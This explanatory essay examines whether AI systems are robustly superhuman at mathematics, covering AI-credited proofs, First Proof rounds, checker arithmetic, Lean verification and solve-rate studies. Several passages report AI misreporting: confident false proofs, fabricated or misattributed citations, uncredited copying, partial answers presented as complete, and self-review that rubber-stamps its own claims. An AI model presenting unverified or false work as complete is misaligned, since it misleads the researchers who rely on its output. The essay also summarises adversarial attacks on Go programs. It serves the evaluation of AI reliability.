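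PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. Specialists who had proved a special case in August have read the proof and written an exposition of it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, does not know how much of the success was due to PSI's harness and how much to the model. He thinks it very likely that people would have found a proof given some more years. If he is right, the result shows that an AI system was faster than a whole field, but leaves open whether it did something that people could never have done.

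### Months of expert guidance

Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in collaboration with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the letter that Alpöge published with the proof. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas he had in a simplified "toy" setting. He then steered the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, where Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof repeats one construction many times, and Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to repeat it about √X times when the relevant sum runs over the whole numbers up to X.

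AI systems had already been working on problems related to the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Claude (2026) was listed as the author of a paper on the zeros of the zeta function. According to a note in the paper, the argument is Claude's, and a person, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In October, an OpenAI model proved that all the zeros the hypothesis covers have a real part within 3/8 of 1/2. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this result implies most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with another OpenAI result and ends on 16 November. A week before he announced the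 proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

The Lean community's checks show that the proof is correct, but how much computing power it took is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that Alpöge had access to Anthropic's resources and did not disclose how much he used.

It is also unclear how much the result depended on Alpöge's guidance. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the process for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says more cautiously that the result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent results. Both are reasonable readings of Alpöge's account, but nobody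 has published an unguided attempt with the same model, and outsiders can't yet reconstruct who supplied which idea. One expert told Quanta that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

### The same theorem from two companies

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s about two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent is the sum of every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products.

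A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the work in the best known method roughly doubles with each extra row. Valiant conjectured that no shortcut exists if one may use only additions and multiplications. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, give Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations as

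2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0.

With logarithms to base 2, the polynomial n¹⁰⁰ equals 2^(100 · log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n times (log n)^(1/3), and the second factor grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds n¹⁰⁰ and every other polynomial. The bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ of the best known method. Complexity theorists had long regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some puzzles whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

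According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude found the proof. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Both came with Lean code. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two methods looked similar at first sight. A single lucky run is an unlikely explanation because two companies' systems proved the theorem, but this doesn't show how much people steered either system.

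### How much credit the AI system can take

When a person supplies a problem and a generic prompt, as in Alpöge's rerun of the five problems, the system does the whole search for the proof, though the person still chose the question. The system also relies on mathematics that people produced, as Gowers has pointed out about the unit-distance disproof, but so does every human mathematician. So it is fair to compare such a result with what a specialist would do with the same problem and the same literature.

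Credit for a result like PSI's goes to the model together with its harness. Engineers chose how the system divides the work and when it stops, and without a run of the bare model, nobody can separate the effect of those choices from the model's own contribution. The result is still evidence of what AI systems can do, but it isn't enough to infer that someone using the model in a chat window would get the same performance.

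Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do since 1859. Alpöge's letter supports crediting Claude with much of the technical work, but the proof can't show that Claude alone is superhuman at problems of that difficulty. A fair test would give the same model the same budget with no guide, or with a less expert one.

Other cases fall between these. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that researchers had sought for decades. It finds the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The three researchers write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

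According to Quanta, OpenAI has signed its results with the company's name since August, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. These bylines reflect policies about responsibility and credit, so a reader can't infer from them how many prompts a proof took.

### Gowers's missing flood

Shortly after OpenAI's ten results, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were not yet better than all people at all aspects of mathematics. They are much faster than people, so if they were also better at everything, he reasoned, there would have been "much more of a flood of results" than ten remarkable theorems and a few earlier ones.

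In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, most of them from a single prompt. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain searches must be. Progress was also rapid on matrix multiplication, where the goal is to find the smallest ω for which computers can multiply n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^ω steps. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* that Google DeepMind lowered the upper bound on ω to below 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In late November, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 2.25.

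Gowers's argument no longer works as it stood because its factual premise is now false, though his conclusion could still be true. He reasoned that superiority at everything would bring a flood of results, but a flood doesn't imply superiority. A fast system that fails at most problems will also produce one if its operators give it enough problems. OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it received in October, so it must have tried more than 3,700. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is little enough computation that a company can run a great many attempts that fail.

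The many problems AI has solved may also be ones that happen to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, concedes that this was reasonable to suspect until November. He changed his assessment after AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, because people had said for decades that solving it would signal very powerful AI. This is a good reply to the charge that AI companies choose their famous problems after the fact, but the Riemann hypothesis is only one problem, and an expert guided the AI that solved it.

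P versus NP, which people also named in advance, remains open. Fortnow believes it needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He gave this view in Fortnow and Gasarch's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), shortly before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and after them he repeated in Fortnow and Gasarch's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody should expect AI to settle the question soon. But an unsolved problem is no evidence that people are better, since they haven't solved it either. Defending Gowers's conclusion for stated problems would require examples of problems that people can solve and current systems can't.

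Gowers also said he would be persuaded that models had reached human level on a much wider class of problems if they proved theorems by methods that are surprising, hard to hit on by accident, and natural in hindsight. Some of the new proofs are surprising. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards the unique games conjecture, read OpenAI's October proof of it and found a bizarre recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness". She suspects that a more natural proof exists. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof may come closer to Gowers's standard. The specialists who read it told PSI that it brings several lines of earlier work together "in a rather magical way".

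## What "robustly" means, and how AI proofs go wrong

A list of famous problems that AI has solved shows what the systems can do at their best. To be robustly superhuman, they must also do about as well when someone runs them again, rewords the problem, moves to another branch of mathematics or searches for problems they get wrong. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p each time it tries. It is robust across repeated attempts if p is close to 1. It is robust to rewording if p hardly changes when someone restates the problem in other notation or adds an irrelevant remark. Across subject areas, the lowest solve rate matters more than the average, since a system that solves 95% of the problems in nine areas and 5% in a tenth still averages 86%. The hardest test uses problems chosen by someone who has studied the system and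 wants it to fail.

A robustly superhuman system would stay ahead of its comparison class on all four tests. People don't do well on all of them, though. Most number theorists would make no progress on a research problem about operator algebras, so a system with weak areas may still perform more evenly across areas than any individual mathematician. Those weak areas would count in a comparison with the whole field, which has specialists in every area.

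### Go programs that lost to weaker players

The board game Go shows that a program can be very strong on average without being robust. KataGo, a Go program, is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't react until the ring was past saving, and lost all of it. More search helped only a little. With 10 million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Strong human players could learn the trick and beat top programs without a computer's help.

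An obvious fix is to train the program against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried this and other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version 91% of the time. After the researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, a new attacker still won 81% of its games. A version with a different kind of neural network lost 78% of its games. Some of the defences stopped the attacks they were built for, but not the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring.

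The comparison with mathematics only partly holds. A Go opponent responds to every move, while a mathematical problem doesn't change. A blunder in Go loses the game, but a mathematician can discard a bad proof and run the system again. An adversary also proves nothing by posing a problem that no person can solve either. The equivalent of the ring would be a family of problems that specialists find manageable but the system reliably gets wrong.

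It also matters how the system fails. If it finds no proof, the user has lost some time and money, but if it produces a convincing false proof, other people may rely on it in their own work. So the lesson from Go applies most directly where nobody can check the output.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

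1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A system that fails nine times out of ten can therefore look very dependable to someone who counts only whether any attempt worked. To benefit from those attempts, a user has to be able to recognise a correct proof. On average, 18 of the 20 attempts are wrong, so picking one at random gives only a 10% chance of getting a correct proof.

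The formula also needs the right p for each problem, not an average over many problems. On *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had proofs accepted for 23 of 398 problems (5.8%) in one run. If every problem had a 5.8% chance of being solved in each run, the model would have solved about 45% of them in ten runs. It actually solved 55 (13.8%), so it must solve some problems fairly often and most of them almost never.

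A checker can turn many unreliable attempts into a usable result if it rarely accepts wrong proofs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts and 100 are correct. The checker accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 100 true proofs and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so nearly a third of the accepted proofs are false. If the problems are harder and only 10 attempts are correct, the same checker accepts 10 true proofs and about 50 false ones, so most of the accepted proofs are false.

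When a statement is false, repeated attempts to prove it make it more likely that a wrong proof will be accepted. Every attempt is wrong, and if each has an independent 5% chance of passing the checker, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Two checkers with 5% error rates would let through only about two of the 900 wrong proofs if their mistakes were independent. But Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité who routinely asks two or three models to attack an argument, warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models' errors are not independent. Idrissi uses their objections to save time and doesn't count their agreement as confirmation. Idrissi worries about small mistakes inside a lot of sensible mathematics, such as an extra hypothesis that slips in or a theorem applied in a setting it doesn't cover.

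Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, describe an experiment in Ansatz, their research harness at UCLA, in which the agents that wrote the intermediate claims also reviewed them. The agents rejected 3 of 831 claims. A fresh verifier then examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, and the verifier was itself a model, so nobody knows how many claims were false. But the agents accepted more than 99% of their own claims, so they were hardly checking them.

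### First Proof in February and June

First Proof has used human experts to check proofs since at least its June round. Before the February round, the organisers tried about 20 candidate questions on models such as GPT-5.2 Pro, partly to see whether a model would find an existing answer. They then published ten of the questions and kept the answers encrypted for a week. In their own tests, Abouzaid and colleagues gave models one attempt per question and found that the best public systems struggled with many of them.

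The scores are rough because nobody formally graded the February entries. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, two of which held up. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five proofs by an unreleased model were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth, for Problem 2, until outside experts found it wrong. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested strategies from earlier attempts, and for some problems they picked the best of several proofs. So the score of five is for a model with skilled people checking its work, and they let at least one false proof through. Another team thought it had solved two of the ten. The first lesson in Armstrong, Kempe and Munos's *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* is that one prompt isn't enough.

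For the June round the organisers ran all the systems themselves. They accepted only systems built on public models, gave each one the ten problems once, and allowed 24 hours without human help. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three entrants were harnesses from universities, including ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which can consult models from several companies. A third, larger round followed in October. These are the scores from the two rounds that experts graded:

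| Round | System | Main model | Solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
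| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Following the referees' reports, the editors rated five of June's 39 anonymous solutions essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions and three in need of major ones, and rejected the other 19. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" because some answers fell near the pass mark. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved that problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Momus also had technical faults, and its score of one probably understates its ability.

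Ten problems are too few to estimate the solve rate precisely. If they were a random sample from a large pool of similar problems, a score of six would give a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 83% for the true rate. The sample wasn't quite random, because the organisers had screened the candidates with several public models, limited to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the ten chosen. The systems would probably have done better on an unscreened set.

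### Problems that people had solved and AI hadn't

In the June round, no system passed Problems 4, 8 or 10, though the contributor of each had a short proof. These are three examples of the kind needed to support Gowers's view.

These weren't the problems that had taken people the most work. Larry Guth of MIT probably spent a third of his working time over two weeks on Problem 4, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The contributor of Problem 10 expected a strong graduate student in the area to need two or three weeks. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, but two of the AI systems solved it essentially flawlessly. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams says the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. With one problem per field, nobody can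 tell whether the systems are weak in whole subject areas or were just given three awkward problems.

AI may have overcome the three failures soon afterwards. In September, the UCLA harness Ansatz, running GPT-5.6 Sol without web access, produced attempted proofs of all three problems that its own verifier accepted as complete. For Problem 4, its operators lifted the time limit and forced a consultation about strategy. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model's acceptance is not expert validation, and the checker arithmetic is a good reason to distinguish the two.

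### The flaws that the referees found

Hairer had complained in February that models rushed past the key step of a proof, and the June referees repeatedly found the same problem. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 was clear until the most important step, where it offered a vague paragraph about "standard arguments" and citations unrelated to the claim. Its answer to Problem 4 quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the theorem does not appear in the Guth paper it cited.

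The error in its answer to Problem 5 was harder to see, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding it. The problem concerned the long-run behaviour of a random process. The proof needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the theorem it relied on gives the property only for almost every starting point, which permits exceptions. Momus made a cruder mistake on Problem 4. It asserted two inequalities in which doubling the box size multiplies one side by 2⁴ and the other by 2⁵, so they can't hold at every size.

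Problem 3 shows that even a pass needs some interpretation. It concerns several coins that each land heads with probability p and have non-negative weights adding up to 1. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, there is a chance of at least p that the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p. Two coins of equal weight rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both must land heads to reach a weight of p, and the chance of that, p², is less than p. Three coins of equal weight rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because at least two must land heads, and the chance of that, 3p² − 2p³, is also less than p.

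The hard part is proving the inequality for p up to 1/3. The contributors suspect that a full answer may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years, and their own proof works only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, and passed. GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both submitted arguments for the entire range up to 1/3, and both failed. Each argument relied on two lemmas attributed to papers that don't appear to contain them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas.

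The referees also found missing citations throughout. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem about paper Möbius bands. Two of them never cited the paper, and one of those two followed parts of it line by line and reused its labels. Poor citation could keep an answer from getting the top grade, but not from passing, because the referees had instructions to grade any comprehensible and correct proof as minor revisions or higher.

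### The October round

The third round kept the 24-hour limit and allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's score of nine gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 98%, which overlaps the interval from June, so the two scores alone are weak evidence of progress. Real progress is still the most likely explanation, because the base models were newer and OpenAI's model on its own showed a matching rise.

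In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), every submission from Humanize, which mainly uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors. "AI systems" in the claim therefore means the best few, in a good harness. Harnesses can add some robustness by repeating and checking the model's work, but this is expensive. ProofCouncil solved two more of the ten problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 instead of $36.

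ProofCouncil still missed one problem that a mathematician had solved. This counts against the claim that today's systems are robustly superhuman, though it is only one problem, and the mathematician was working in their own speciality with no 24-hour limit.

### False statements, rewordings and admitting failure

A mathematician asked to prove a false statement ought to notice that it is false. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered recent contest problems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, treated the false statement as true 29% of the time. That model is now several generations old.

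Some First Proof problems leave the solver to decide whether a statement is true, though none asks for a proof of a false statement. Problem 1 asks whether a certain kind of structure exists. In June, Momus tried to prove that it doesn't, but it does. Momus also tried to prove a false statement for Problem 8. The three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro all reached the right answer to Problem 1. On Problem 7, where the contributors had spent two or three hours trying to prove the wrong answer, all four systems found a counterexample.

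The systems were inconsistent about admitting failure. ProofCouncil stated very clearly that it hadn't proved the main result of Problem 4. The UCLA harness acknowledged the gap in its answer to Problem 5, and Momus described its answers to Problems 2 and 5 as partial. But on Problem 9, Momus first called its solution partial and then wrote much of the rest as if it were complete. The referees' summaries mention no admission of failure in any of GPT-5.5 Pro's five failed answers. OpenAI's prompt told the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which discourages such admissions, so some of this overconfidence may come from the instructions rather than the model.

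The October round introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. Correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with 0 for no submission. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability q has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so it should submit only if q exceeds 1/2. Siege declined five of the ten problems. Three of its five submissions were correct, a slightly lower proportion than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. Abstaining only helps if a system can tell which of its proofs are wrong, and these numbers are too small to show whether Siege could.

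Rewording a problem used to make models fail more often. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Across the whole test, such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

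Problem 2 in First Proof's June round was a much harder test of the same ability. Schwartz restated the Möbius band theorem for a different class of maps so that a system couldn't apply the published result directly. Three of the four systems recognised the connection and adapted the proof. The fourth, Momus, applied the original theorem to maps it doesn't cover. This is encouraging for the other three, but it is only one problem, and it tests whether a system can adapt a proof to a new setting. A proper test of rewording would give the same system many equivalent versions of each problem and compare the solve rates.

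### What a Lean check removes and what it leaves

With Lean as the checker, and the proofs written in Lean, the system would get its 100 correct proofs accepted out of the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example. Barring bugs in the checker, Lean would reject all the false ones. Even 20,000 attempts to prove a false statement would produce no accepted proof. The proofs a system delivers can therefore be almost always correct even if most of its attempts are wrong.

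An AI system whose proofs must pass a Lean check can still fail to produce one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 conjectures with Lean-checked submissions, and the model resolved two. The other 66 attempts cost several hundred dollars each and reached the spending limit without a verified submission, but they put no false theorem into circulation. Written proofs still put false theorems into circulation, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to withdraw three and repair 14 within days of its October release.

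Lean would have rejected most of the mathematical errors from June. A Lean proof must include the standard arguments it relies on, and it can't use a theorem that doesn't exist or treat "almost every" as "every". But Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker result than the one Problem 4 asked for, and Momus based its answer to Problem 10 on an invented definition. Lean catches such substitutions only if someone has written a faithful formal statement of the problem in advance.

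Some requests can't be stated formally. Problem 9 asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, which means a natural family of objects that the numbers count. Lean could confirm that a proposed family has the right size, but not that it is natural. Three systems gave correct answers, but the referees found all three answers somewhat contrived.

Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits earlier work. Douglas, Gross and three other physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the atomic nucleus, exists as a mathematical object. They write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. The formal theorem was also "a bit too weak" at first to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the physicists wrote stronger tests,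 which the submission passed.

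## How often AI solves problems that were not picked for success

OpenAI called its ten August results "a selection", and Willison noticed that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Without that count, the list is a poor guide to reliability. Ten solutions could be 83% of 12 problems attempted or 1% of 1,000. Readers need the solve rate, which is the share of attempted problems that the model solved, under a stated budget and number of attempts.

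Selection also happens when no company chooses what to publish. Anyone can give a chatbot an Erdős problem, and people who get a proof are far more likely to post about it than people who get nothing. Measuring a solve rate requires recording the failures too, and preferably choosing the problems before running the model.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI said in October that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts it released fall into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one solved problem, the solve rate is about 9%.

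Some accounts describe the 372 as problems and others as results or groups, and a group can contain more than one problem. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Fortnow's website, puts the Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures in a single group. If OpenAI counted each such pair as two of the 4,000 problems, the model made progress on slightly more than 372 problems.

It makes a bigger difference what one counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions in special cases for another 27%, and that 42% come with a complete Lean certificate. As shares of all the problems the model tried, these are much smaller:

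| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

Some of the certified results may be partial. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found mismatches with the papers' main theorems in about one case in eight.

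The errors found so far would barely change the rate. The three withdrawals and 14 repairs affect at most 17 of the 372 groups, or under 5%. The withdrawals came less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). But specialists had had only a few days to read the 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Some of the papers also depend on each other. One, about whether an algorithm can tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release, so its proof fails if either of them is wrong.

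The cost per result should also include the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the average for each result, would cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The failures may well have cost more, since a model can stop once it has a proof. Some results were also more expensive than the average. OpenAI says that its result on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

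The standard procedure used one agent and one prompt for almost every October result. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that contrasts this with the Navier–Stokes effort, in which 10,000 agents used millions of dollars' worth of computing. The single prompt suggests that people did little to steer the model once it had started, but a prompt can itself contain a lot of help. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

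Outsiders couldn't repeat the run because OpenAI had not released the model. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better research tools.

The October count is still a great improvement on August's list. A 9% solve rate on open problems would be extraordinary for any mathematician, but it also means the model failed on roughly 3,600. How much those failures matter depends on how hard the problems were, which can't be determined from the total.

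### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

Even a company that counts its failures chooses which problems to try. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) chose problems at random instead. They drew from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of which appeared after the start of February 2026. Two AI models filtered out conjectures that were already settled or that a paper mentioned only as background, leaving 1,924. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures didn't get more weight.

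GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures, with access to the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones that remained unresolved, starting from the first model's notes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unresolved after that.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples offered | Proofs offered | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
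| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

Together, the models offered candidate solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures (62.5%), typically for a few dollars each at most. Each solution was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, and 84% passed, which leaves about 105, or just over half of the sample. No experts checked the solutions, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as rates of newly solved open problems.

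Some of the candidates also rely on loose wording. Suppose an author conjectures that every group of a certain kind contains an element of order 2, and assumes, without saying so, that each group has more than one element. The trivial group, which contains only the identity, refutes the conjecture as written but not the idea behind it. One model offered the trivial group as a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory. Another answer was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The models had instructions in the prompt to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

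A model reviewer classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would try them early. Five of the six from GPT-6 Astra Pro required a less obvious choice. An off-the-shelf counterexample can still refute a conjecture, because mathematicians sometimes publish conjectures that nobody has tried to break. It helps the author, who has to repair the statement or drop it, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can solve problems on which people have worked hard.

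The unresolved answers from GPT-6 Astra Pro contained a median of eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues write that these answers seemed close to a solution. But the number of statements a model had proved in a failed attempt didn't predict whether the next model would succeed. In one third-pass answer, the model reported that an inequality central to the previous attempt was false.

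### Conjectures with Lean proofs

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) avoided the problem of unchecked candidates by accepting only Lean proofs. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The conjectures come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue to which mathematicians and amateurs contribute. The team behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system had asked the model Gemini to pick, from 2,649 open OEIS conjectures, 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean, and 492 were usable.

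Each model got one attempt per conjecture and could prove either the conjecture or its negation. With a limit of $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Adamczewski also ran newer models on a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 44%.

The larger budget explains only part of that rise. Solve rates rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so a fourfold increase should add about six points. The better model probably accounts for some of the rest, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction.

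Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it solved, but it failed on 345 others. If each failed attempt used its full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. That is still cheap, but it is more than twelve times the average for successful attempts alone.

These conjectures are a good test of whether AI can settle modest open questions without help, and the Lean check makes the solutions far more trustworthy than OpenConjecture's candidates. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can solve problems that matter to many mathematicians. The catalogue lists no links or references for the sequences behind 47% of them, and one prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. Some of the formal statements may also misstate the conjecture, and a misstated version is often easier to prove or refute than the intended one.

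### Problems that specialists consider important

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in the late summer of 2026. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose those that were both significant and difficult, and the 68 he chose became the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

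Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various agent set-ups:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts at the other problems failed. The model solved two of these problems every time, three some of the time, and the other 63 never. Counting every attempt, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 to solve five problems, or over $44,000 each, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

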